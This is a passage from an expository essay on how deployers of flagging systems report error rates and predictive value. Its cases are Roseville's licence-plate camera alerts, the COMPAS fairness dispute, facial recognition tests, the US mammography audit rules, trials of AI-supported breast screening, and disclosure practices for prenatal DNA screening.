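Police in Roseville, California, use Flock Safety cameras to read the licence plates of passing cars and compare them with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. Of 1,427 alerts for stolen or felony vehicles in 2023 and 2024, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 (29%) were correct matches, according to an analysis Business Insider published in July 2026. The Roseville Police Department gives the same numbers on its website.

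The department's 71% "misread rate" is the share of alerts that came from misread plates, though it sounds like the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* confuses the two in its headline, which says that the cameras get plates right only 29% of the time. Misreading an ordinary car's plate causes an alert only if the misread number happens to be on the hotlist, so the 1,011 misreads don't include those that caused no alert.

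Flock called the 71% figure a "mischaracterization". According to *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026), the company says its cameras read more than 96% of plates correctly in optimal conditions. Both figures can be true. Suppose the Roseville cameras read ten million plates, an invented number since the department does not publish the total. At 96% accuracy, they would misread 400,000. If one in 400 of those misreads matched a hotlist entry, the cameras would produce about 1,000 false alerts, close to the actual number. Those false alerts would be only 0.01% of plates read but 71% of alerts, because wanted cars are so rare.

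An officer deciding whether to stop a car needs the 71%. The 96% is useful to a police force choosing between products, but only if its cameras will work in similar conditions. According to Flock, Roseville had older hardware and had mounted its cameras higher and farther from traffic than the company recommends. The city had also asked for cameras that photographed only the backs of cars. Flock says performance has since improved significantly, but the police department disputes this.

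Roseville's officers must check the plate by eye and confirm that the vehicle is still wanted before stopping it. The department says none of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest. The 71% therefore measures the software's alerts, not the decisions police made after checking them. A deployer should publish figures for both, since the checks might not always work so well.

Even the 29% may overstate the predictive value. Roseville counts an alert as correct if the plate matches the hotlist, so its 416 correct matches could include some vehicles that should no longer have been on the list. In Los Angeles, police cameras made more than 210.5 million plate reads in August and September 2025, and officers accepted 161 alerts as accurate plate matches but then found that the vehicles were not stolen, according to an inspector general's report quoted in 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over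 Innocent People*. The cameras had read these plates correctly, but the alerts were still false positives.

### The dispute over COMPAS

An overall rate can hide large differences between groups, and the choice of denominator can change which group seems worse off. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, ProPublica, 2016) compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Like ProPublica's analysis, the table treats a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as a true case.

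| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Prevalence | 51% | 39% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that the score was biased against black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, the score flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. It also missed more of the white defendants who reoffended.

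Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied in *COMPAS Risk Scales* (Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan, 2016) that flagged defendants in both groups were rearrested at similar rates, 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The company considered predictive value the appropriate test because a judge who sees a score does not yet know who will reoffend.

ProPublica and Northpointe both did their arithmetic correctly, but they divided the same wrong flags by different totals. ProPublica divided by the number of defendants who were not arrested again, and Northpointe divided by the number flagged. COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 black defendants, who made up 45% of the 1,795 black defendants not arrested again and 37% of the 2,174 flagged. It wrongly flagged 349 white defendants, who made up 23% of the 1,488 white defendants not arrested again and 41% of the 854 flagged. Black defendants therefore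 fared much worse by ProPublica's measure and slightly better by Northpointe's.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Could a better-designed score have satisfied both sides? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that it could not, as long as prevalence differed between the groups and some flags were wrong. Her argument rearranges the definitions. For every correct flag, a system makes (1 − predictive value) / predictive value wrong ones. The number of correct flags is sensitivity times the number of true cases. Multiplying these and dividing by the number of innocent people gives:

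false positive rate = [prevalence / (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − predictive value) / predictive value] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and predictive value, their false positive rates can differ only because of prevalence, and the group with the higher prevalence must have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are a system that never flags anyone wrongly and one that catches no true cases.

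An invented example has 10,000 people in each group, with sensitivity of 80% and predictive value of 50% in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 20% |
| True cases | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wrongly flagged | 800 | 1,600 |
| Innocent people | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

The system catches the same share of true cases in each group, and its flags are equally reliable, but an innocent person in group B is 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly accused as one in the other group. The odds of being a true case differ between the groups by the same factor. Making the flags more reliable by the same amount in both groups would lower both false positive rates, but the ratio between them would stay the same as long as any wrong flags remained.

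Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If two groups differ in prevalence, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within each group, give true cases the same average score in both groups, and give everyone else the same average score in both groups. To see why, let *a* be the average score of true cases, *b* the average score of everyone else, and *p* the prevalence. In a calibrated system, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*b* = *p*(1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same for two groups with different prevalences, the equation can hold for both only if *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, which means the system predicts perfectly.

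The difference in prevalence accounts for about 15 of the 21 percentage points separating the COMPAS false positive rates for black and white defendants. If the score had the same sensitivity and predictive value for black defendants as for white defendants, Chouldechova's formula would still give them a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The rest of the gap arises mainly because the score flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were arrested again than of the white defendants who were.

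This does not make the gap fair. A court could decide that a false positive rate of 45% is too high for any group, whatever its cause, and stop using the score or raise the threshold. The prevalence figures are also disputable because they count arrests rather than offences. If police are more likely to arrest black people for the same behaviour, policing explains part of the difference in prevalence.

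### Which figures to publish by group

A deployer that had to publish only one fairness figure could choose the one on which its system looked best, or change the system to improve that figure in a way that harms people. In the invented example, the agency could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging another 1,000 people in group A. Both rates would then be 20%, but nobody in group B would be better off. If the agency instead found better evidence about group B and cut that group's false positive rate to 8.9% without losing sensitivity, the predictive value for group B would rise to 69%. An official who treated all flags alike would then be wrong in half of the flagged cases in group A but in fewer than a third of those in group B.

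In the facial recognition test, the software performed better for black volunteers than for white volunteers on sensitivity, but worse on false positive rate. At a low threshold of 40 with the full watchlist of 180,000, average sensitivity was 97.4% for black volunteers and 94.2% for white volunteers, while the false positive rates were 7.0% and 0.3% respectively. The composition of the watchlist is unlikely to explain the gap in false positive rates, since the laboratory had included about equal numbers of Asian, black and white faces.

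The overall rate can also meet a standard that one group's rate does not. Guidance from the College of Policing suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than one in 1,000 people in most deployments. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the National Physical Laboratory expected a rate of one in 1,900 overall but about one in 375 for black women. The estimate for black women is rough because it is scaled from a small number of false alerts, but it was enough for the laboratory to judge the software not equitable at this setting.

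A deployer should publish four counts for each group: people examined, people flagged, flags found to be wrong, and an estimate of the true cases missed. Anyone can calculate prevalence, sensitivity, the false positive rate and predictive value from these. The deployer should list unresolved flags separately, as Greater Manchester Police does, instead of counting them as correct.

Some deployers do not know how many people in each group their systems examined. The Met immediately deletes the biometric data of passers-by who do not match the watchlist, which protects their privacy but leaves no record of who they were. The Met can still calculate predictive value by group from the alerts alone. It would have to estimate the make-up of the crowd to calculate the false positive rate by group, for instance by having observers count a sample of passers-by.

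Without such an estimate, the Met's latest breakdown is hard to interpret. Eight of the 10 false alerts in its annual report involved black people. According to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, the force said that the sample was very small and the imbalances were not statistically significant. But if false alerts had fallen at random on the people scanned, the probability that eight or more of the 10 would involve black people was below 5%, unless about half of those scanned were black. Black people may make up that share in some of the places where the Met uses the cameras, or the force may have used a different test. It should publish the comparison behind its conclusion.

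A lack of statistical significance can also mean that there were too few errors to detect a difference. At a threshold of 55, the laboratory considered the Corsight software equitable after finding no significant variation in false positives. But there were only seven false alerts, involving three volunteers, none of them white, and the laboratory acknowledged that these were too few to reveal variation. Deployers with so few errors should publish the counts with a margin of uncertainty and combine several years of data before claiming that groups fare equally.

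If the counts reveal a large gap, Cofone and Strandburg would apply a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the deployer could rebut by explaining the gap. This fits the theorem well, because unequal rates may reflect biased data, a badly chosen threshold or a difference in prevalence, and one cannot tell which from the rates alone. Cofone and Strandburg also argue that deployers can publish error rates without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the system.

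## How mammography came to report recall, detection and predictive value

A breast-screening clinic is in the same position as the benefits agency in the invented example. Few of the women it examines have cancer, so most of those it flags do not have it. Since September 2024, American rules have required mammography clinics to calculate how many women they call back, how many cancers they find and how often the women they flag most seriously turn out to have cancer. This requirement took effect almost 32 years after Congress first regulated mammography, and clinics still do not have to publish the results.

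A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. At a screening visit, a woman without symptoms has a standard set of images taken, and a radiologist either clears her or recalls her for more. If the additional images look suspicious, the radiologist recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some tissue and a pathologist checks it for cancer. The pathologist's finding is the reference standard, so clinics learn through routine care whether many of their flags were right. HMRC had no such finding when it ended Child Benefit payments to people who did not reply.

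### From voluntary audits to a federal rule

By the early 1990s, radiologists were checking their readings against biopsy results, and experts had set a goal of recalling no more than 10% of screened women. But a 1995 study found recall rates ranging from 3% to 57% across facilities, according to *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005), an expert committee review from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council.

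The American College of Radiology, the radiologists' professional body, ran a voluntary accreditation programme. In 1992 it also issued the first version of the shared reporting categories now known as BI-RADS. A radiologist assigns category 1 or 2 to clear the woman, category 0 to call her back for more images, and category 4 or 5 to recommend a biopsy. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another examination after about six months.

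Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in October 1992, after Senate hearings revealed poor equipment, badly trained staff and a lack of inspections. From October 1994, every facility outside the Department of Veterans Affairs needed a certificate from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to operate lawfully. The FDA had about 10,000 facilities to certify in two years, so it began with interim rules taken mainly from the American College of Radiology's voluntary standards.

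The FDA's *Quality Mammography Standards* (1997), which took effect in April 1999, introduced a duty to track outcomes in detail. Each facility had to follow up its positive mammograms, compare the pathology results with the radiologist's report, and analyse the data at least once a year, for each radiologist and for the whole facility. If a facility learned that a woman it had examined later developed breast cancer, it had to review her earlier mammograms.

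But the 1997 rule named no metrics. A facility could comply by matching reports to biopsies without calculating any rates. The regulations also defined a positive mammogram as one the radiologist called "suspicious" or "highly suggestive of malignancy". So facilities did not have to find out what happened to women recalled only for more images, although these were most of the women they flagged.

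In 2005 an Institute of Medicine committee proposed that every facility calculate three figures: the share of biopsy recommendations that turned out to be cancer, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, and the share of women with an abnormal reading. AuntMinnie's *IOM advocates more monitoring of ailing mammo services* reported that the committee wanted to make all three mandatory. The FDA adopted a similar set in its *Mammography Quality Standards Act* final rule (2023).

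| Required figure | What the facility counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Patients diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of a positive mammogram | All patients with a "suspicious" or "highly suggestive" mammogram |
| Cancer detection rate | Screened patients diagnosed within a year of the first mammogram, after a recall or a biopsy recommendation | Patients, in thousands |
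| Recall rate | Screening mammograms marked as needing additional imaging | All screening mammograms |

### Three predictive values for the same women

An abnormal mammogram may lead to a biopsy recommendation and then to a biopsy. The College defines a separate predictive value for each of these three stages, as Hussain, Omar and Shah set out in *The Breast Imaging Medical Audit* (2021). PPV1 is the share of abnormal screening results that lead to a cancer diagnosis within a year. PPV2 is calculated from radiologists' biopsy recommendations, and PPV3 from biopsies performed.

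Onega, Kerlikowske and colleagues (2023) analysed 458,175 American screening examinations from 2011 to 2018 in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*. The examinations used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image of the breast.

| Measure | What counts as a flag | Flags | Cancers within a year | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
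| PPV1 | Abnormal screening result, usually a recall | 38,203 | 2,638 | 6.9% |
| PPV2 | Biopsy recommended | 7,546 | 2,429 | 32.2% |
| PPV3 | Biopsy performed | 6,490 | 2,303 | 35.5% |

A clinic with these results could truthfully say that 7% of its flags were right or that 36% were, depending on whether it counts recalls or biopsy recommendations as flags. A woman who is called back needs the first figure, and it should reassure her, since about 13 out of 14 recalled women do not have cancer. If her radiologist then recommends a biopsy, her chance of cancer is about one in three.

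PPV3 rests on the best evidence, because a pathologist has examined every case it includes. But it leaves out 1,056 examinations after which the radiologist recommended a biopsy and none was recorded. Only 12% of those women were diagnosed with cancer within the year, so leaving them out raises the predictive value. HMRC's two predictive values for its 2024 pilot differed for a similar reason.

Counting only from the biopsy recommendation, as PPV2 does, can also hide misses. Of the 2,638 cancers among women with an abnormal screening result, 209 do not appear in the PPV2 row. Either the follow-up images did not lead to a biopsy recommendation, or the recommendation never reached the researchers' records. If a radiologist recalled a woman with cancer and then wrongly cleared her, she would be a true positive in PPV1 and would be left out of PPV2.

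### Which variant and which follow-up period

When the FDA proposed the new requirements, several commenters asked which of these predictive values it meant. The FDA replied that its definition was "essentially identical" to PPV2 for screening. It called this a minimum and let facilities calculate other versions too. It refused to adopt the definitions in any particular edition of BI-RADS because that might restrict how mammography develops.

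Under this choice, a woman who is recalled and then cleared by further imaging does not lower the clinic's predictive value. About 80% of the abnormal results in the tomosynthesis data never led to a recorded biopsy recommendation. These women appear only in the recall rate, so a clinic that published only its predictive value would leave out most of its false positives.

Commenters also asked the FDA to separate screening from diagnostic mammograms, which are for women with a lump, another symptom or an abnormal screening result. The Institute of Medicine committee had called this separation "absolutely essential", because cancer is much more common among women with symptoms. The FDA restricted the detection and recall rates to screening, but the rule's wording defines predictive value for any patient with a positive mammogram. A hospital that sees many women with lumps will therefore tend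 to report a higher predictive value than a screening centre whose radiologists are just as good.

The FDA defended having only one detection rate by arguing that the required predictive value is "essentially equivalent" to a detection rate for diagnostic mammograms. They are not equivalent, because a predictive value divides the number of cancers by the number of women flagged, while a detection rate divides it by the number of women examined. In a national sample of diagnostic mammograms from 1996 to 2000, which the Institute of Medicine committee cites, the predictive value was 31.5% and the detection rate was 25.3 per 1,000, or 2.5%.

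The rule's definition of the detection rate is also incomplete, because it gives a ratio "per 1,000 patients" without specifying whether these are all screened patients or only those with an abnormal result. The College's definition uses everyone examined, and facilities will presumably do the same. For the tomosynthesis data, that gives 5.8 per 1,000, while dividing by the number of abnormal results would give 69 per 1,000.

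The other dispute was about how long to wait before judging whether a reading was correct. Some commenters wanted clinics to follow each patient until her next screening, which may be more than a year away, but the FDA kept a fixed period of one year. A longer wait gives more cancers time to appear, so some false positives would become true positives and some true negatives would become false negatives, even though the radiologist did nothing differently. One year is somewhat arbitrary, but clinics that all use it can compare their figures.

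The FDA's recall rate counts only mammograms marked "Incomplete: Need additional imaging evaluation". The fifth edition of BI-RADS also counts a "probably benign" reading at screening as abnormal. A radiologist who labelled doubtful cases "probably benign" instead of recalling them would therefore have a lower recall rate under the FDA's definition but not under BI-RADS. The FDA answered that radiologists rarely do this and that clinical guidance discourages it. The Institute of Medicine committee was more concerned in 2005, citing studies in which some radiologists had used the category for women who needed more images immediately.

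### The national figures

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's regional registries link mammography records to cancer registries, so its researchers can count missed cancers as well as false alarms. *National Performance Benchmarks for Modern Screening Digital Mammography* (Lehman, Arao and colleagues, 2016) used the consortium's data on 1.7 million screening mammograms from 2007 to 2013. It reported an average recall rate of 11.6%, a detection rate of 5.1 cancers per 1,000 screens, a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%.

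These rates are enough to reconstruct what happens in 100,000 screens. Radiologists recall 11,600 women and find 510 cancers. If 510 is 86.9% of all cancers, the total is about 587, and radiologists clear about 77 women who have cancer.

| | Cancer within a year | No cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 510 | 11,090 | 11,600 |
| Cleared | 77 | 88,323 | 88,400 |
| Total | 587 | 99,413 | 100,000 |

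PPV1 is 510 / 11,600, or 4.4%, which matches the figure Lehman and colleagues report. Radiologists recalled about 23 women for every cancer they found. About 11% of women without cancer had a false alarm at a single screen, and those who return every year face that risk each time.

A clinic with the same results could truthfully say that 99.9% of the women it cleared were free of cancer, but so were 99.4% of all the women it screened.

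A panel of experts chose the acceptable ranges that the College publishes, and Hussain and colleagues list them. The table compares these ranges with the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's averages. The last column gives the share of radiologists reading tomosynthesis images who were within each range. Those figures come from the Consortium's newest benchmarks, *Performance Measures*, which cover 3.7 million examinations from 2011 to 2021 and were updated in 2026.

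| Measure | Acceptable range | Digital, 2007–2013 | Digital, 2011–2018 | Tomosynthesis, 2011–2018 | Radiologists within range, 2011–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 5–12% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 8.3% | 71.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 2.5 or more | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 75% or more | 86.9% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Specificity | 88–95% | 88.9% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 72.1% |
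| PPV1 | 3–8% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 6.9% | 57.6% |
| PPV2 | 20–40% | 25.6% | 27.9% | 32.2% | 58.4% |

Almost all radiologists find enough cancers to meet the standard, but more than a quarter fall outside the range for recall. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Abnormal Screening Mammography Interpretations 2007-2013* reports that a tenth of radiologists recalled 6.3% of women or fewer and another tenth recalled 18% or more. A woman's chance of a false alarm therefore depended a great deal on who read her images.

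The better figures for tomosynthesis are partly due to differences between the women screened. Those who had tomosynthesis were more likely to have had breast cancer before (9.6% against 5.8%, where their history was known), and a higher prevalence of cancer raises both the detection rate and the predictive value. Onega and colleagues acknowledge this problem but cite another analysis that adjusted for differences between the women and still found a lower recall rate with tomosynthesis.

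### Why radiologists read the measures together

The ranges for predictive value have an upper limit as well as a lower one because a very high value can mean that a radiologist is missing cancers. The Institute of Medicine committee explained this with an argument the radiologist Edward Sickles made in 1992. A radiologist who recommends biopsies only for large, typical-looking tumours will have a high predictive value but will miss small, subtle ones, which may matter more to find because treatment can start earlier.

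An invented example shows how each measure can mislead. Three radiologists each read 10,000 screening mammograms from similar women, of whom 60 have cancer.

| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Recall rate | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
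| PPV1 | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Specificity | 90.4% | 98.2% | 90.1% |

A and C look equally good if only recall is reported, although A finds two and a half times as many cancers. B and C have the same detection rate, but C causes more than five times as many false alarms. B has the best predictive value and specificity but misses two-thirds of the cancers. A reader needs both the recall rate and the detection rate to tell that A is the best of the three at finding cancer and that C is worse than B.

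PPV1 is the detection rate divided by the recall rate, so a clinic that knows those two rates can calculate it. The FDA chose a later predictive value, which measures how well the clinic's radiologists decide whom to send for a biopsy and can't be calculated from the other two rates.

A predictive value above the range is not always a bad sign. At least a quarter of the radiologists in Onega and colleagues' tomosynthesis data had a PPV1 above 8%, yet 97.6% of all the radiologists met the standard for detection. Most of those with a high predictive value were therefore finding enough cancers. The researchers suggest that the ranges, which experts based partly on older film mammograms, are out of date.

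Sensitivity measures missed cancers directly, but most clinics cannot calculate it. They would have to know which of the women they cleared were later diagnosed, perhaps at another hospital, and the Institute of Medicine committee estimated that fewer than 5% of American facilities could get this information from a cancer registry. The detection rate is a partial substitute that requires only the results of women the clinic flagged. If it is unusually low for the population, the clinic is probably missing cancers.

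A clinic's cancer detection rate has to be judged against the population it serves, because a clinic with older patients will find more cancers whatever the skill of its radiologists. Rates for an individual radiologist are also based on very few cancers. To stay qualified, an American radiologist has to read 960 mammograms every two years, and one who reads only that many screening images may see two to four women with cancer in a year. If a radiologist saw three such women, missing one cancer would reduce the radiologist's measured sensitivity from 100% to 67%.

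The benefits agency could report the same figures. It flags 2% of claims, catches 4 wrongful claims per 1,000 examined, and has a predictive value of 20%. If it raised its threshold as in the earlier example, the predictive value would rise to 50%, but the detection rate would fall to 3 per 1,000. Readers would then see that part of the improvement came from letting more wrongful claims through.

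### Calculated but not published

American clinics must calculate these figures but have to show them to almost no one outside the clinic. FDA inspectors check each year that a facility has done the calculations. They generally do not record the values, as the agency confirmed in both the 2023 rule and its guide for small facilities, *Mammography Quality Standards Act and Regulation Amendments* (2024). The facility must give each radiologist their own results and the facility's overall results. It decides who else, "if anyone", may see them, and it can discard the data after the next inspection.

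A woman choosing a clinic can check in a public FDA database whether it has a certificate, but she cannot look up its recall rate. After her mammogram, the clinic must send her a letter with a federally prescribed paragraph about her breast density, but it does not have to include how often its flags are right. The Consortium's public benchmarks pool results from participating facilities, so they show what is typical in the country but not how a particular clinic performs.

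The FDA says the audit is meant to let each facility assess and improve its own performance, and some evidence suggests that feedback helps. In a survey that Hussain and colleagues cite, about 90% of radiologists received audit reports, and 75% of those believed that the reports had improved their interpretation. In the UK's national programme, the recall rate fell from 7% to 4% and the detection of small invasive cancers rose from 1.6 to 2.5 per 1,000 after radiologists began receiving personal and group reports. But these radiologists also had specialist training and had to read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and the Institute of Medicine committee does not separate the effects of these measures from those of the reports.

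Canada has also published these figures for its organised screening programmes. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's (2019) report on the programmes' quality gives their sensitivity, predictive value and abnormal call rate, which is Canada's term for the recall rate. It also covers biopsies that found no cancer and invasive cancers diagnosed after screening, so the public can see both kinds of error.

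It is reasonable to be cautious about publishing results for individual radiologists or small clinics, because a few cancers more or less can change the figures considerably, their patients differ, and a radiologist who feared a bad public score might recommend biopsies only in obvious cases. These objections apply much less to a government department that decides a million claims a year. With 20,000 flags and a predictive value of 20%, the margin of error from chance alone would be about half a percentage point if the department had checked every flag. The American precedent therefore supports requiring deployers to calculate a set of metrics with fixed definitions, but Canada is the better model for publishing them.

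### Trials of AI reading

Researchers who test AI in mammography report the same measures, so readers can see whether the software improved the results or only moved the threshold for recall. In MASAI, the largest randomised trial, Swedish researchers assigned about 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. With AI support, about 90% of examinations needed only one radiologist.

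The trial's results came out in stages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives the recall rates from the interim analysis, and *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the predictive values. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates for the whole trial. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), added data on missed cancers.

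| MASAI result | Women analysed | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | First 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Predictive value of a recall | First 80,033 | 28.3% | 24.8% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | All 105,915 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | All 105,915 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | All 105,915 | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | All 105,915 | 98.5% | 98.5% |

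Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The interval cancer and sensitivity figures come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, and the specificity figure comes from The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI-supported mammography screening*.

If the trial had reported only a clearance rate, AI support would have looked slightly worse, at 97.8% against 98.0%. The other measures show that the radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers, with a small increase in recalls. The evidence on missed cancers is weaker, because the trial established only that AI support was not substantially worse on interval cancers. The difference in its favour was small enough to be due to chance.

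For every 1,000 women screened, AI support found 1.4 more cancers but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2. The rest of the extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening, or ones that would never have caused harm.

Even without AI, the Swedish radiologists had a predictive value more than five times the American PPV1 of 4.4%, with almost the same detection rate. They recalled 2% of women, compared with 11.6% in the United States. In 2005, the Institute of Medicine committee had already written that American radiologists recalled more women than those in other countries without detecting more cancers. The sensitivity figures are not directly comparable, because the Swedish 73.8% includes cancers that appeared before the next screening, up to about two years later, while the American 86.9% includes only those that appeared within one year.

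Studies of AI in routine use are less conclusive than a randomised trial, but those from Germany and Denmark report both the predictive value of a recall and the cancer detection rate. The German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that its predictive value was 17.9% with AI and 14.9% without it. In Denmark, predictive value rose from 22.6% to 33.6% after the national programme introduced AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth. Radiologists could have raised predictive value by recalling only the most obvious cases, but they would then have found fewer cancers. Instead, the detection rate in Germany was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and in Denmark it rose from 7.0 to 8.2.

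## Prenatal blood screening and the limits of voluntary disclosure

American mammography clinics calculate their predictive values because federal law requires it. For prenatal blood tests, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), a professional body, set a broader standard in 2016 that covered marketing as well as results, but laboratories did not have to follow it. About a year and a half later, researchers checked the ten companies selling the tests and found that none followed all of it.

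The tests, known as noninvasive prenatal screening, look for chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome from about the tenth week of pregnancy. By late 2022 they were the primary screening test in about 60% of American pregnancies, as Palomaki, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *Prenatal screening for trisomy 21 (Down syndrome) using first- and second-trimester biochemistry*.

### One blood sample, several predictive values

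The placenta releases fragments of DNA into the mother's blood, where they mix with her own. In a common version of the test, the laboratory counts how many fragments come from each chromosome. A fetus with Down syndrome has three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If a tenth of the DNA in the sample comes from the placenta, the third copy raises the count for chromosome 21 by about 5%. The laboratory flags the pregnancy if the excess is too large to be chance. About 1% of samples give no result, usually because they contain too little placental DNA.

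A doctor checks a flag by sampling the placenta or the fluid around the fetus, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. Sometimes the placenta has the abnormality and the fetus does not, according to FDA's *Genetic Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening Tests May Have False Results* (2022). The laboratory has then counted correctly, but the flag is still a false positive, just as a stolen-car alert is false if the licence plate was read correctly but the car has since been recovered.

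The same blood sample can be tested for several conditions, and the test's predictive value differs greatly between them. The error rates below come from ACMG's guideline *Noninvasive prenatal screening (NIPS) for fetal chromosome abnormalities in a general-risk population* (2023), and the prevalence figures come from Palomaki and colleagues. Multiplying them gives the expected number of flags per million pregnancies.

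| | Down syndrome | Edwards syndrome | Patau syndrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chromosome | 21 | 18 | 13 |
| Prevalence at 12 weeks | 1 in 281 | 1 in 1,122 | 1 in 3,505 |
| Sensitivity | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Correct flags per million | 3,520 | 880 | 265 |
| Wrong flags per million | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| Predictive value, calculated | 90% | 56% | 40% |
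| Predictive value, found in studies | 91.8% | 65.8% | 37.2% |

The test produces as many wrong flags for Patau syndrome as for Down syndrome, but Down syndrome is 12 times as common.

Microdeletions, in which a small piece of a chromosome is missing, are mostly rarer still. Each affects between one in 2,000 and one in 20,000 births, according to *Navigating Noninvasive Prenatal Screening for Subchromosomal Abnormalities* (Talati, Hardisty and Vora, 2022). FDA puts the predictive value of a microdeletion flag at 2% to 30%, depending on the condition. CLN, a magazine for laboratory staff, gives a figure of 15% for Prader-Willi syndrome, which affects about one birth in 20,000. To reach 15%, the test can wrongly flag at most about one in 3,500 unaffected pregnancies. If the syndrome were as common as one in 400, the same test's predictive value would be about 90%.

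The predictive value also depends on the mother's age, because older women are more likely to have a fetus with Down syndrome. ARUP's *Positive Predictive Value of a High-Risk Noninvasive Prenatal Screening Result*, a table from a nonprofit laboratory in Utah, gives a predictive value of 42.3% for a woman whose risk before the test was one in 500 and 93.9% for one whose risk was one in 25. With the average error rates in ACMG's guideline, the predictive value for the woman at one in 500 would be about 83%. A laboratory therefore cannot use another's predictive value as its own, even for the same condition and the same prior risk.

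### No figure, no test

Medical Xpress' *ACMG releases updated position statement on noninvasive prenatal screening* (2016) summarises the statement's 44 recommendations for doctors and laboratories. ACMG recommended that laboratories state the detection rate (the geneticists' name for sensitivity), specificity, and positive and negative predictive values for every condition they screened for, in their marketing materials and when reporting results. It also recommended that laboratories not offer screening for a condition if they could not report all four figures for it.

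A doctor can combine the first two figures with a woman's age to estimate the predictive value of her result. The negative predictive value is much less useful for a rare condition, since a laboratory could reach 99.995% for Prader-Willi syndrome by reporting a negative result for every woman without testing anyone.

For small deletions and duplications, ACMG let laboratories calculate predictive values from validation studies and an estimated prevalence, as long as they said so. A company could therefore publish all four figures without following up its own customers. This made it possible to introduce a new test, but an error in the assumed prevalence would carry over into the published predictive values.

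For *Adherence of cell-free DNA noninvasive prenatal screens to ACMG recommendations*, Skotko, Allyse and colleagues (2019) collected sample reports and other materials from the companies performing the tests commercially in the United States on 1 January 2018. For the common trisomies (an extra chromosome 21, 18 or 13) and for extra or missing sex chromosomes, they scored whether each company gave the four figures and the fetal fraction, the share of the DNA that comes from the placenta. They also reviewed the patient education materials and noted which companies screened for rarer conditions.

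Nine of the ten companies reported the fetal fraction, and eight followed the advice not to screen for trisomies of other non-sex chromosomes. Reporting of the other measures was inconsistent. No company met every recommendation for laboratories.

"None complied fully" is a severe test, since a company fails it whether it missed one item or most of them. Five of the ten auditors had also helped write the 2016 statement, so they knew what it meant but were judging compliance with their own rules. The more serious failure, which Skotko described to Reuters, is that some laboratories reported results simply as positive or negative, which left parents unable to tell a 95% chance of Down syndrome from a much lower one (Carroll, 2019, *No U.S. labs follow all guidelines for 'cell-free' prenatal testing*).

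An auditor can confirm from documents that a company has printed a predictive value, but checking the value requires pregnancy outcomes. In *Positive predictive value of non-invasive prenatal screening for fetal chromosome disorders*, Neufeld-Kaiser, Cheng and Liu (2015) independently calculated predictive values from the results of patients at their own referral centre. They noted that the laboratories selling the tests had sponsored nearly all the published accuracy studies.

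### Were the flags "wrong"?

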